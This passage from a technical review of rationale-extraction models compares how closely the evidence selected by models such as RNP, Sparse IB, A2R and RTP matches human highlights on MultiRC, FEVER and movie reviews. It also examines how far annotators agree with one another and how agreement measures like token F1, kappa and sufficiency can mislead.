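| One sentence, with highlights | 67.4 ± 0.4 | 45.0 ± 0.7 | 46.1 ± 0.6 |
| Up to two sentences, with highlights | 65.5 ± 3.6 | 49.0 ± 2.6 | 51.4 ± 2.8 |

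The label scores are close to those of BERT on the full passage, which is surprising for a task that is supposed to require several sentences. The large deviation for one sentence comes from a single failed run, in which none of the selected sentences was part of the human evidence. In the other two runs, 51% and 53% were. The average token F1 of 20.9 therefore combines one score of zero with two of about 31.

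The failed run probably always selected the option with no sentence, since almost any other selection pattern would sometimes have matched some of the evidence by chance. Its label F1 was still 60.9, which would explain how the collapsed RNP in ERASER could score 0.648 with an empty rationale.

The two successful runs agree with people better than the average suggests. Their precision is above 50%, more than three times chance. Their F1 is limited because they select one sentence, while the human evidence always spans at least two. Selecting a correct sentence every time would give a sentence-level F1 of only about 61.

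Without highlights, the version that could choose a second sentence chose only one 99% of the time, so that option doesn't explain the rise in the average to 27.7. When trained on highlights, it chose two in about half of the cases, but the second was often unnecessary. Glockner and colleagues looked at cases where the supervised version selected the unsupervised version's sentence plus another. When the supervised version had judged the answer true, the shared sentence alone led to the same judgment 96.8% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the added sentence alone.

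### True answers and false answers

The best single-sentence model selected human-highlighted evidence far more often for true answers than for false ones. The table shows how often its selected sentence was part of that evidence in the validation set, alongside results for the best model trained on highlights.

| Correct label | Predicted label | Labels only | With highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
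| True | True | 79.4% | 86.5% |
| True | False | 62.3% | 78.2% |
| False | True | 45.9% | 52.4% |
| False | False | 36.2% | 80.3% |

Glockner and colleagues conclude that the model needs evidence to accept an answer but can reject one because it finds no support. In one of their examples, the question is what Mary was doing when Max saw a squirrel, and "reading" is a false answer. The model correctly rejected it and selected "Max and Mary would go on all sorts of adventures together" as its rationale. That sentence is unrelated to reading or squirrels, but most others in the passage would be no better a basis for "false". The supervised model made the same prediction from a sentence about Max chasing the squirrel.

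Highlights raised the share of correctly rejected answers for which the model selected human evidence from 36.2% to 80.3%, but the best achievable label performance stayed about the same. The model could learn to select the human evidence for false answers, but the labels provided little training signal for doing so.

To find out whether their training method caused this behavior, Glockner and colleagues removed all the highlighted sentences from the validation passages and tested an ordinary BERT classifier on the rest. It still recognized 81.8% of the false answers but only 28.4% of the true ones. Without the evidence, BERT labeled most answers of both kinds "false", so the 81.8% doesn't show that it could detect false answers. Because this default is correct for false answers, a selector trained on labels loses little by choosing irrelevant text for them.

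### Word overlap

Many of the selected sentences share words with the candidate answer. Glockner and colleagues measured what fraction of the content words in the question and in the answer also appeared in the selected sentence. When the model judged an answer true, the overlap with the answer was usually high, and the overlap with the question mattered less. Supervision hardly changed this pattern, but for answers judged false it led the model to select sentences that share words with the question and not with the answer.

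Word overlap can lead a model to the right evidence, since a sentence that supports an answer often repeats its words, but it can also mislead. For example, one question is where Jenny and her friends fell asleep, and the false answer is "in the water". The label-only model selected a sentence about the friends changing into their bathing suits and going to the water, and judged the answer true. The supervised model selected the sentence about falling asleep and correctly judged the answer false.

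To test how well word overlap alone works, Glockner and colleagues built a simple model. It counts the words that each sentence shares with the question and with the answer, weights the question count by 0.4 and the answer count by 1, and picks the sentence with the highest total. A logistic regression then predicts the label from that sentence's two counts. Its label F1 was 63.5 on the validation set, which they also used to choose the weights, and 58.1 on the test set. That is above the 36.3 for always choosing the more common label and about nine points below BERT.

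They also split the test set by how many of three single-sentence models judged an answer correctly:

| Single-sentence models that were right | Answers | Word-overlap model, label F1 | BERT on the full passage, label F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2,314 | 69.7 | 93.3 |
| Two | 1,114 | 45.2 | 65.7 |
| One | 779 | 37.5 | 43.9 |
| None | 641 | 28.8 | 11.8 |

The full-text BERT model could combine sentences from anywhere in the passage, yet it failed on most of the answers that the single-sentence models got wrong. Some shared errors are likely, since all of these models use BERT. Still, if the full-text model often combined several pieces of evidence, it should have done much better in the last row.

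Training on human highlights doesn't stop extractors from relying on word overlap with the question. Chen and colleagues inserted a misleading sentence into each passage, made by changing some words in the question and answer. Their Sparse IB model selected this sentence 35.8% of the time when trained only on labels, and 58.7% when trained with highlights. The insertion also reduced label accuracy more in the version trained with highlights, by 5.0 points compared with 1.8. That version may have learned from the highlights that evidence resembles the question, which is usually true but made it more likely to select the misleading sentence.

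### FEVER

Glockner and colleagues' single-sentence model fails on film reviews but does very well on FEVER, in which a model judges whether a Wikipedia article supports or refutes a claim. One sentence is enough evidence in 98.7% of the training cases, and a refuted claim normally has a sentence that contradicts it. Trained without any highlights, the model has a token F1 of 73.7 ± 3.9, and its label accuracy of 90.1% matches BERT's 90.2%. The dataset doesn't fully explain this agreement with people, since other label-only models have a much lower token F1 on FEVER. Sparse IB has 42.7, and the RNP in *What to Learn, and How* has 22.6. Selecting exactly one sentence suits evidence that is usually one sentence long. High agreement doesn't mean that the evidence alone determined the prediction. The single-sentence model's label F1 was only 65.1 on a separate test set in which clues in the wording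 of the claims no longer help.

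## Movie reviews

The movie dataset contains 2,000 film reviews from an internet newsgroup, each labeled positive or negative. Bo Pang and Lillian Lee published the reviews in 2004, and Omar Zaidan, Jason Eisner and Christine Piatko later added human highlights. The average review has 774 tokens in 37 sentences, about five times the length of a beer review. ERASER uses 1,600 reviews for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing.

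The highlights are phrases that support the label, not whole sentences.

### Old and new highlights

The original highlights may not cover all the evidence in a review, so a model loses precision when it selects good evidence that the annotator skipped. To avoid this, DeYoung and colleagues hired two fluent English speakers through the freelancing platform Upwork to mark all the evidence in the 200 test reviews, which took about five minutes per review. The training reviews kept their original highlights.

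ERASER also has exhaustive highlights for 50 validation reviews, which show how much the two kinds differ:

| | Older highlights (training) | Exhaustive highlights (50 validation reviews) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens marked | 9.35% | 19.1% |
| Highlights per review | 8.7 | 11.8 |
| Average length in tokens | 7.7 | 12.8 |

A model trained on the older highlights learns to select too little text. If it reproduced the older style perfectly, and everything it selected was also in the new highlights, the shares in the table would give it a precision of 1, a recall of 0.49 and a token F1 of 0.66. An older phrase of average length inside a new one of average length has an IOU of 0.60, not far above ERASER's threshold of 0.5. On this dataset, the score of a model trained on highlights is therefore a poor guide to the best score a label-only model could reach.

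The new annotators also differed from each other. On 96 reviews, individual annotators averaged 0.693 precision, 0.989 recall and 0.799 token F1 against the majority vote. With two annotators, a recall this close to 1 suggests that the "majority" consists of the tokens both marked. In that case, their F1 against each other would be only about 0.69.

DeYoung and colleagues don't report the marked share for the test reviews, but published scores give a rough estimate. In their results, a random ranking has an AUPRC of 0.259, which in long texts is close to the marked share. The other three estimates in the table come from the full-text row of Paranjape and colleagues, from the precision and recall of Storek and colleagues, and from the random baseline of Brinner and Zarrieß.

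| Study | Implied marked share | Token F1 for highlighting everything |
|---|---|---|
| Storek and colleagues | 20% | 0.33 |
| Paranjape and colleagues | 21% | 0.35 |
| DeYoung and colleagues | 26% | 0.41 |
| Brinner and Zarrieß | 31% | 0.48 |

The differences probably come from how each study averages its scores and how it handles reviews longer than 512 tokens, the most that BERT can read at once. The last column may be slightly too high where a study averages F1 over reviews. Still, a token F1 of 0.40 would be better than highlighting everything in one study and worse in another, so each score should be compared with a baseline from the same study.

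### RNP and the sentence pipeline in ERASER

On the movie reviews, RNP and the BERT-to-BERT pipeline of DeYoung and colleagues have these scores:

| Model | Trained on highlights | Label F1 | IOU F1 | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | no | 0.920 | 0.012 | 0.322 |
| RNP | yes | 0.914 | 0.124 | 0.285 |
| BERT-to-BERT | yes | 0.860 | 0.075 | 0.145 |

The label-only RNP has the best label F1 and token F1 of the three, but its IOU F1 is almost zero. Selecting scattered words would explain this, because isolated words count toward token F1 but are too short to match a highlight of about 13 tokens.

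A model that selected nearly the whole review would also get a moderate token F1 and an IOU F1 near zero, because its one long span would not match any single highlight. DeYoung and colleagues don't report how much text RNP selected, so this remains possible. Either way, RNP's token F1 of 0.322 is below the 0.41 for highlighting everything, and selecting a random 43% of the tokens would score about the same as RNP.

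Training on the older highlights raised RNP's IOU F1 tenfold but lowered its token F1. The mismatch between the highlights could explain both changes. The model may have learned to select connected phrases, as the annotators did, but also to select as little text as the older highlights cover.

The pipeline's token F1 is low, at 0.145, mostly because it selects only one sentence. An average sentence has 21 tokens, while people highlighted about 200 tokens in an average review, or 26% of the text. Even if they had highlighted every word of the selected sentence, the token F1 would be only about 0.19. IOU F1 is similarly limited to a maximum of roughly 0.16, because one sentence can match at most one of about 12 human-highlighted spans.

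Glockner and colleagues scored the same pipeline on whole sentences and found a precision of 87.9%. So it usually selected a sentence that contained human-highlighted evidence, but its token F1 was low because it selected so little of that evidence. RNP could select any number of words, which gave it a large advantage on token F1.

### Sparse IB compared with chance

Sparse IB can select many sentences. On the movie reviews it keeps the top 40%, and Paranjape and colleagues report these scores on a scale from 0 to 100, with an IOU threshold of 0.1:

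| Model | Label F1 | Token F1 | IOU F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 91.0 | 35.1 | 47.3 |
| No length penalty | 78.2 | 24.6 | 37.9 |
| Sparse Norm | 78.6 | 23.5 | 34.7 |
| Sparse Norm-C | 81.8 | 22.8 | 34.4 |
| Sparse IB | 84.0 | 27.5 | 39.6 |
| Sparse IB, a quarter of the reviews with highlights | 85.4 | 28.2 | 43.4 |

As on MultiRC, the full-text row is consistent with a model that highlights everything, and Sparse IB scores lower than that and no better than chance. Annotators marked 21% of the text, so highlighting a random 40% of it would give a token F1 of about 28. Sparse IB's F1 of 27.5 implies a precision of about 21%, the same as the share annotators marked.

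The three baselines that learn from labels alone score below 28. They may have tended to select short sentences, in which case 40% of the sentences would contain less than 40% of the words. The 512-token limit could also have cut off the ends of long reviews, where critics often give their verdict.

Adding highlights for a quarter of the training reviews raised token F1 by only 0.7 points, compared with 29 points on MultiRC. The number of examples may be the main reason, since a quarter of the movie training set is 400 reviews, while a quarter of MultiRC's is about 6,000 examples. The older highlights can't fully explain the small gain, because BERT-to-BERT learned from them to find marked sentences.

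IOU F1 also depends heavily on which kind of highlights is used. Sparse IB scored 22.3 on the validation reviews and 39.6 on the test reviews. A version that selected 98% of the sentences scored 24.2 on the validation reviews, and selecting the full text scored 47.3 on the test reviews. The test scores are nearly twice as high, mainly because the test highlights cover more text. In both sets, selecting all or nearly all of the text scored higher than Sparse IB.

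Paranjape and colleagues also tried a version that selects individual words and uses the BERT and recurrent layers from ERASER's models. Its label F1 was 93.5 and its IOU F1 was 52.1, compared with 92.0 and 48.9 for Sparse Norm-C with the same layers. This IOU F1 isn't directly comparable with the lower one in the full-text row, where each sentence appears to count as a separate span. Paranjape and colleagues don't give a token F1 for this version.

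### Praise in negative reviews

Critics usually discuss both strengths and weaknesses, so a review often contains evidence for both labels. Sparse IB, for example, misclassified a negative review of *Babe: Pig in the City* as positive. The critic calls the original *Babe* the best family film since *The Princess Bride* and mentions the sequel's rave reviews, but later describes the sequel as more painful than funny. Sparse IB based its prediction on sentences that praise the first film or mention the sequel's rave reviews.

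This problem is worse for the model by Glockner and colleagues, which classifies each sentence separately and predicts from the one with the highest confidence. Trained on labels alone, it reached a label F1 of 53.3 ± 14.1, compared with 90.1 for BERT on the full review and 33.3 for always predicting the same label. Half of the sentences it selected contained human-highlighted evidence. Its token F1 was 7.8 and its IOU F1 was 3.2, but these scores have the same low upper limits as the pipeline's.

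Glockner and colleagues illustrate the cause with five consecutive sentences from a negative review. The first four praise the scenes between the two main characters, the acting and a subplot about one character's father. The fifth, which contains the human highlight, concludes that the film "ultimately fails" because it is incoherent and its action scenes are overly familiar. A person who read only one of the first four sentences would think the review was positive.

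During training, the model computes a loss for every sentence using the label of the whole review. It can reduce the loss on the praise in this review by treating praise as a sign of a negative review or by becoming less confident about sentences with praise. Both changes make positive reviews harder to recognize. On the validation set, the model recognized 93% of the negative reviews but only 32% of the positive ones, even though it had trained on equal numbers of each.

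Its mistakes fit this account. For a positive review of the political satire *Primary Colors*, it selected "so really it's scary" instead of several sentences of clear praise, and predicted "negative". For another positive review, it selected a sentence of praise but still predicted "negative".

Glockner and colleagues also blame the small number of training reviews and the length of the reviews. But when the same model was also trained on human highlights, its label F1 rose to 85.6, and the share of its selected sentences that contained human-highlighted evidence rose to 86.9%. The model can therefore judge reviews from single sentences if it learns which sentences reflect the overall verdict, but it didn't learn this from the labels alone.

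RNP doesn't have this difficulty, because its predictor can weigh several passages against each other. This may help explain why it predicts labels well but agrees poorly with human highlights. In a negative review, annotators highlight only the criticism. A selector that selected equal amounts of praise and criticism would give the predictor a fair summary of the review, but its precision could not exceed 50%.

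### More reviews to learn from

For the movie reviews, Storek and colleagues set their BERT version of A2R to select the highest-scoring 20% of tokens. On ERASER's test reviews, it had a token F1 of 36.4, averaged over five seeds. The original A2R scored 34.9 and HardKuma 27.0.

With 20% of the text marked, a random selection of this length would score about 20, and highlighting everything would score about 33. The BERT version is therefore well above chance but only slightly better than highlighting everything. As on MultiRC, training with random words in the rationale raised agreement, to a token F1 of 38.6. Label accuracy rose from 84.0% to 85.7%.

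Storek and colleagues built a larger film dataset to replace the beer data. It has 50,000 unhighlighted reviews from the film website IMDb, with 40,000 for training and 10,000 for validation. All 2,000 older reviews serve as the test set. To make sure that no review was in both groups, they searched for shared sentences of at least five words, ignoring very common words, and found none.

The older reviews come from a different source and are often longer, so the dataset also tests how well a model handles a change in the kind of text. The researchers kept the selector's pretrained BERT fixed in one comparison and trained it along with the rest of the model in the other.

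| Selector's BERT | Random words in training | Label accuracy | Precision | Recall | Token F1 | IOU F1 (threshold 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | no | 85.0 | 21.9 | 47.4 | 30.0 | 29.9 |
| Fixed | yes | 85.8 | 22.3 | 48.2 | 30.5 | 30.7 |
| Trained | no | 82.4 | 20.2 | 43.7 | 27.6 | 29.1 |
| Trained | yes | 87.9 | 24.4 | 52.7 | 33.3 | 38.4 |

These token F1 scores are lower than those on ERASER's test reviews, but the agreement is better relative to chance. The precision, recall and 20% selection rate imply that humans marked 9.2% of the text, which is in line with the older highlights, the ones available for most of these reviews. Selecting a random 20% of the tokens would score about 13, and selecting all of them would score about 17. The best possible 20% selection would score 63. Even the weakest version scores well above the random and select-all baselines.

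The best version's precision is 2.6 times chance level, compared with 1.9 times on ERASER's test reviews. The larger training set may have helped, but the older highlights could also be easier to find. An annotator who marks only some of the evidence may choose the most obvious phrases, which a model is also likely to select.

Storek and colleagues mention two features of the reviews that limit agreement. The highlights are inconsistent, covering a few very short phrases in one review and several sentences in another. Reviews also tend to repeat the same judgment, so a selector can leave out much of the evidence without making the label harder to predict.

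### One model that classifies and explains

Brinner and Zarrieß's rationalized transformer predictor (RTP) agrees most closely with the exhaustive test highlights. It is a single BERT that reads the whole review and, in the same pass, labels it and scores every token.

The model produces a separate set of scores, called a mask, for each class. In a negative review, the mask for "negative" should cover the criticism, and the mask for "positive" can cover any praise. Brinner and Zarrieß consider separate masks unnecessary for movie reviews, which have only one label each. Separate masks matter more for their invasion biology abstracts, which can belong to several classes.

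To obtain connected phrases, the model lets every word influence the mask of its neighbors. It gives word i two numbers, a weight wᵢ and a width σᵢ. The influence of word i on word j is

w(i→j) = wᵢ × exp(−d(i, j)² / σᵢ)

where d(i, j) is the distance between the two words. The mask value of word j is

mⱼ = sigmoid(Σᵢ w(i→j))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. For example, suppose every word has a weight of −1 and a width of 3, which a penalty in the training loss favors. Every mask value is then about 0.04. If one word's weight rises to 6, its mask value rises to 0.98, and the mask values of words one, two and three places away rise to 0.88, 0.23 and 0.06. If two such words are separated by a single word, that word's mask value is above 0.99, so the gap disappears. With widths close to zero, each word's weight would affect only its own mask value.

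The training loss has a part for the label and a part for the mask. The label part is the usual cross-entropy of the prediction from the complete review. For the mask part, the procedure makes two altered copies of the review x using the mask m for the correct class c:

kept = m · x + (1 − m) · b

removed = (1 − m) · x + m · b

Here b is an uninformative filler vector. The first copy keeps what the mask selects, and the second keeps everything else. Both copies pass through the same model. The loss is low if the model predicts the correct label from the first copy and gives that label a probability below a small threshold on the second. Further penalties keep the masks short and the widths close to 3. Because the mask can take any value between 0 and 1, training can use ordinary gradients without sampling.

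The results on the altered copies train the model to set its masks, but not to classify masked text. This is the main difference from a select-then-predict model, whose predictor learns from the selected text and uses only that text. Brinner and Zarrieß argue that their rationales explain the prediction instead of determining it, and that the selector cannot pass the label to a predictor in code. But any word in the review can affect the label, so the exclusion guarantee no longer holds, and whether the mask covers the words that matter has to be tested.

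Brinner and Zarrieß tested RTP's masks by deleting the highest-scoring words, from the top 5% up to the top 95%. On average, this lowered the probability of the correct label by 0.851, compared with 0.238 when words were deleted in random order. When they kept only the highest-scoring words, the probability was slightly higher than on the full review. These results suggest that the masks identify words that matter to the prediction, but RTP has an advantage in both tests because it is trained on almost the same objective.

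### How RTP compares

The table shows agreement on the test reviews. Token F1 and span F1 are calculated on selections with as many tokens as the annotators marked. Span F1 averages the best overlap for each span instead of using a threshold.

| Model | Trained on highlights | Label F1 | AUPRC | Token F1 | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | – | – | 0.316 | 0.312 | 0.002 |
| Two-player model (RNP) | no | 0.930 | 0.516 | 0.508 | 0.066 |
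| Three-player model | no | 0.955 | 0.458 | 0.465 | 0.023 |
| A2R with BERT | no | 0.955 | 0.474 | 0.486 | 0.046 |
| A2R with random words in training | no | 0.950 | 0.483 | 0.492 | 0.044 |
| RTP | no | 0.975 | 0.567 | 0.544 | 0.195 |
| Supervised model | yes | 0.980 | 0.670 | 0.626 | 0.169 |

RTP's token F1 is about three quarters of the way from chance to the supervised model's score, and that of the two-player model, a BERT version of RNP, is more than 60% of the way. Both also exceed the token F1 of 0.48 that results from highlighting the whole review, although this comparison favors them because the researchers supplied the correct highlight length for each review.

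The difference in span F1 is much larger. RTP scores three times as high as the two-player model, which selected many of the right words but not the right phrases. RNP usually addresses this by penalizing breaks in the selection. Brinner and Zarrieß found that strengthening this penalty soon led a model to select either every word or none.

Results from their earlier method, MaRC, suggest that the smoothing formula accounts for much of the gain in span F1. MaRC uses the same formula but optimizes a separate mask for each review after an ordinary classifier has finished training. Its token F1 is 0.423, well below the two-player model's, yet its span F1 is 0.118.

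Training one network on many reviews seems to improve agreement with human highlights. Brinner and Zarrieß trained a network to imitate MaRC's masks, and it reached a token F1 of 0.534, far above MaRC's own score. They suggest that a mask optimized for a single review picks up accidental features of that review, and that these largely cancel out when one network is trained on many reviews.

RTP's loss also penalizes leaving evidence out of the mask, whereas an RNP selector can omit evidence once it has selected enough for the prediction. The penalty should improve agreement when annotators were asked to mark all the evidence. But the three-player model, which adds a second predictor to RNP for the same purpose, has a lower token F1 than the two-player model, so penalizing omissions doesn't by itself ensure better agreement.

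RTP even beats the supervised model on span F1. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute this to the older highlights, from which the supervised model learned to mark shorter spans than those in the test set. They don't describe such a mismatch for the invasion biology abstracts, where the supervised model scores higher than RTP on span F1, 0.257 to 0.194.

RNP's good result on movie reviews doesn't carry over to those abstracts, which are a harder task. The two-player model's token F1 there was 0.270, not far above the 0.222 expected by chance, while RTP scored 0.416. Separate masks for each class probably account for part of that difference.

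The comparison has two weaknesses. Brinner and Zarrieß chose the training epoch partly by AUPRC against the validation highlights, so human annotations had some influence on models that otherwise learned only from labels. They avoided span scores here because the validation highlights are much shorter than those in the test set. They also don't report how much the scores vary between random seeds. The large gap in span F1 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 0.036 gap in token F1 between RTP and the two-player model is less certain.

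### Explaining an ordinary classifier afterwards

Methods that score words after training give more evidence that a classifier can depend on words people didn't highlight. DeYoung and colleagues applied three of them to a classifier with a label F1 of 0.970:

| Method | AUPRC | Drop in probability after deleting top words |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 |
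| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 |

The order reverses between the two columns. Deleting the words LIME ranked highest changed the prediction most, but its ranking agreed least with people. The deletion test favors LIME, as on e-SNLI, but LIME's agreement with people was also fairly close to chance in the study by Brinner and Zarrieß, with an AUPRC of 0.379 against 0.316 for chance.

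The two goals don't always conflict. Shapley value sampling measures how the prediction changes as words are added in many random orders. In the same study, it had an AUPRC of 0.442, and deleting its top words lowered the probability by 0.827. But its span F1 was only 0.020, because it gives high scores to a few informative words spread across the review.

Researchers now also use the movie highlights to assess explanations of large language models. In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) had a commercial language model classify reviews, then trained a simple additive model to predict its answers from random subsets of the words. The additive model scores each word by how much it reveals about the language model's answer. Rawal and colleagues report that these scores align with the human highlights. But the language model received each review in full, so a high score means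 only that a word helps predict the answer, and the language model may have relied on other words.

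## How far human highlights can serve as the standard

The agreement scores for all four datasets are calculated by taking one set of human highlights as the correct answer. But two people highlighting the same text rarely mark exactly the same words, so even a careful person wouldn't get a perfect score. A fairer target for an extractor is the score a second person would get.

### Agreement between annotators

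DeYoung and colleagues report human agreement for most of the ERASER datasets, but they measured it in different ways. On movie reviews and e-SNLI, they compared each annotator with the majority vote of a group that included that annotator. On MultiRC, they had members of their team highlight some passages again and compared the results with the existing highlights.

| Dataset | Annotators per text | Texts | Cohen's kappa | Precision | Recall | Token F1 | Estimated F1 between two people |
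|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 2 | 96 | 0.712 | 0.693 | 0.989 | 0.799 | 0.69 |
| MultiRC | 2 | 99 | 0.728 | 0.695 | 0.910 | 0.749 | 0.75 |
| e-SNLI | 3 | 9,807 | 0.743 | 0.812 | 0.853 | 0.799 | 0.67 |

The last column is estimated from the published precision and recall. It is lower than the published F1 for movie reviews and e-SNLI because the published scores compare each annotator with a majority highlight that their own marks helped decide. Suppose three people each highlight two words in a phrase about a beer's color. One marks "ruby" and "color", another "ruby" and "pleasant", and the third "pleasant" and "color". Any two of them share one word, so their token F1 is 0.50. Two people marked each word, so the majority highlight contains all three, and each person scores 0.80 against it.

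With three annotators, precision and recall are enough to undo this effect. Let n₁, n₂ and n₃ be the numbers of words that exactly one, two and three people marked. Then

precision = (2n₂ + 3n₃) / (n₁ + 2n₂ + 3n₃)

recall = (2n₂ + 3n₃) / (3n₂ + 3n₃)

F1 between two people = (n₂ + 3n₃) / (n₁ + 2n₂ + 3n₃) = precision × (2 − 1/recall)

The formula gives 0.67 for e-SNLI. It is exact for pooled words and approximate for averages over many texts. For the two movie annotators, the estimate is their precision against the words both marked. The MultiRC figure needs no correction. So although MultiRC has the lowest published F1 of the three datasets, it probably has the highest agreement between two people.

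This changes the target on e-SNLI, where the RNP model trained with highlights scored 0.692. That is well below 0.799 but about what one annotator would score against another. The RNP model trained on labels alone scored 0.379, far below both.

Cohen's kappa, the other measure in the table, corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of tokens that both sides mark or both leave out. The chance level pₑ is the share expected if each side had marked as many tokens as it did, but at random. In the earlier 20-token beer review, people marked seven tokens and the model selected four, with three in common. The two sides agree on 15 tokens, so pₒ is 0.75. The chance level is 0.35 × 0.20 + 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.59, and kappa is 0.39.

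On a single text, kappa turns out to be token F1 rescaled so that chance scores 0:

κ = (F1 − F1 (random)) / (1 − F1 (random))

Highlighting the whole text has a kappa of 0, however much of it people marked. Kappa therefore avoids the main weakness of token F1.

### Agreement on beer reviews

ERASER doesn't cover the beer reviews, but the paper that introduced their sentence labels does report agreement. McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012), in *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*, first paid crowd workers to label the sentences of 1,000 reviews by aspect. The workers agreed with the researchers' own labels only about 30% of the time (kappa 0.11). The researchers then hired two people who could answer simple questions about beer. These two labeled the same 1,000 reviews independently and agreed with a kappa of 0.93. Some knowledge of beer helps because a reviewer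 may write "stale hops, but a velvety body", where "hops" refers to taste and "body" to feel.

If the same kappa held for appearance alone, the token F1 between the two experts would be about 0.94, but that would measure agreement about what a sentence discusses. McAuley and colleagues didn't ask anyone to mark the words that justify a rating, so their paper doesn't report how well people agree on evidence.

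Kappa also allows a rough comparison between extractors and people. Liu and colleagues' RNP models that selected about 20% of a beer review have kappas of about 0.65 on appearance, 0.4 on aroma and 0.5 on palate, converted from the published scores. On MultiRC, Sparse IB has a kappa of about 0.06, compared with 0.73 for people. On movie reviews, the BERT version of A2R has a kappa of about 0.2, compared with 0.71 for people.

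Language models that highlight the evidence for their own answers fall in between. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) reports kappas mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 on two English subsets of its data, but only 0.12 to 0.24 on evidence for claims.

Some disagreement between annotators reflects real differences rather than carelessness. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) collected labels and highlights from 744 people in six groups defined by age and ethnicity. Even when all the groups chose the same label, they differed systematically in what they highlighted. Explanations of 16 ordinary classifiers agreed best with older or white annotators, and larger models didn't agree better than smaller ones. An agreement score therefore depends partly on who the annotators are.

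### Enough evidence or all the evidence

Highlights can contain enough evidence to justify the label or all the evidence for it. DeYoung and colleagues generally require only enough to justify the label. They regard the highlights in MultiRC and e-SNLI as more or less complete by design, and they had the movie test reviews highlighted again to make them complete.

The difference can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a film review has 1,000 tokens, 200 of which are evidence. One annotator marks all 200, and another marks only 100 of them. The table shows three possible selections. The first two are spread evenly over the evidence, and the third contains only phrases that both annotators marked.

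| Selection | Against all 200 tokens: precision, recall, F1 | Against the 100 tokens: precision, recall, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, half of them evidence | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.33 |
| 50 tokens, all evidence | 1.00, 0.25, 0.40 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.33 |
| 50 tokens, all evidence, the obvious phrases | 1.00, 0.25, 0.40 | 1.00, 0.50, 0.67 |

Incomplete highlights halve the precision of the first two selections and leave recall unchanged. They also give the same F1, 0.33, to a selection that is half irrelevant and one that is entirely relevant. For the third selection, they double recall instead. Complete highlights measure precision fairly, but they lower the recall of any extractor that stops once it has enough evidence, which the usual length penalty encourages.

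Low recall of human highlights does not harm prediction on movie reviews, but it does on MultiRC. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, tested the effect of missing evidence by gradually moving randomly chosen words from the highlights back into the rest of the text. On movie reviews, a RoBERTa classifier could still make nearly the same prediction from the remaining highlights, and the rest of the text quickly became informative enough too, so the highlighted phrases are largely redundant with one another. On MultiRC and e-SNLI, predictions from the highlights deteriorated quickly, while predictions from the rest of the text improved only slowly, because the highlighted words are useful mainly in combination.

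### Predicting from the highlights alone

If human highlights are a good standard, a classifier should be able to predict the label from them. As on MultiRC, Paranjape and colleagues compared predictions from the highlights alone with predictions from the full text on four other datasets:

| Dataset | Full text, label F1 | Highlights only, label F1 |
|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 66.8 | 76.6 |
| Movie reviews | 91.0 | 97.0 |
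| FEVER | 89.5 | 91.8 |
| BoolQ | 65.6 | 85.9 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 52.1 | 71.7 |

The human highlights gave better predictions on all five datasets. Taken at face value, this means extractors would have predicted better on every dataset if they had matched the highlights.

But the "full text" in BoolQ and Evidence Inference was only an excerpt. The documents are so long that Paranjape and colleagues kept only the passage that best matched the words of the question. On Evidence Inference, only 51.8% of these passages contained any human-highlighted evidence, so the model often had nothing relevant to read. Movie reviews often exceed BERT's 512-token limit. DeYoung and colleagues' classifier, which could read complete reviews, scored 0.970, the same as the highlights-only model. The six-point gain on movie reviews may therefore come only from fitting the evidence within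 BERT's limit. MultiRC passages are much shorter, so length probably doesn't explain the gain of nearly ten points there.

A more serious objection is that the annotators' highlights may reveal the label. Jakobsen and colleagues point out that people who create such datasets usually receive the correct label before they highlight anything. In a negative film review, for example, the predictor receives only the criticism and needs only to detect its tone. To make the same choice, a selector would first have to classify the review as negative, so the score of 97.0 partly measures the annotators' knowledge of the label.

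On e-SNLI, the number and position of the highlighted words also help predict the label. Carton and colleagues found that people highlighted close to 40% of the words in entailment pairs but only 16% in neutral pairs, where the rules barred them from highlighting the premise. In their experiments, RoBERTa trained on full sentence pairs lost accuracy when tested on the highlights alone. Training it on highlights as well raised its accuracy above that of the full-text model. The model may have needed to get used to fragments, but it may also have learned that a missing premise means "neutral".

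This objection applies much less to MultiRC, because a question's true and false answers share the same highlights. The highlights do show the model where to look, but a good selector should do that too. The MultiRC result is therefore the best evidence that the extractors would have predicted more accurately if they had selected the text people highlighted.

### Measuring how informative highlights are

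A common measure of how much the highlights tell a model is sufficiency. Carton and colleagues define it as

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(highlights))

where p is the probability that a classifier gives to the label it predicted from the full text. A value of 1 means that the highlights alone support the prediction at least as strongly as the full text does. A companion measure, comprehensiveness, is the drop in probability after deleting the highlights.

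Sufficiency can be misleading when a model favors one label by default. In a dataset of Wikipedia comments, RoBERTa predicted "no attack" even for an empty text, so an empty highlight looked perfectly sufficient. Carton and colleagues rescaled the measure so that an empty text scores 0. If the probability is 0.9 for the full text, 0.7 for the highlights and 0.5 for an empty text, the ordinary sufficiency is 0.8 and the rescaled value is 0.5.

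Human highlights often scored poorly. On five of the six datasets, their sufficiency was lower for RoBERTa, the most accurate model, than for simpler classifiers such as logistic regression. Some failures came from annotation errors, such as a highlight that left out the album's title for the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. Others came from the model. In one e-SNLI example, the premise describes a man who sits on a couch, and the hypothesis says he is "laying down". A person can find the contradiction from "sits" and "laying" alone, but the sufficiency of those words for RoBERTa was only 0.002.

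Sufficiency also doesn't reliably indicate whether highlights help prediction. It was about 0.85 on both MultiRC and a set of short film-review excerpts, but when Carton and colleagues gave the full-text model only the highlights, its accuracy rose on MultiRC and fell on the excerpts. They conclude that researchers shouldn't simply treat human highlights as a gold standard.

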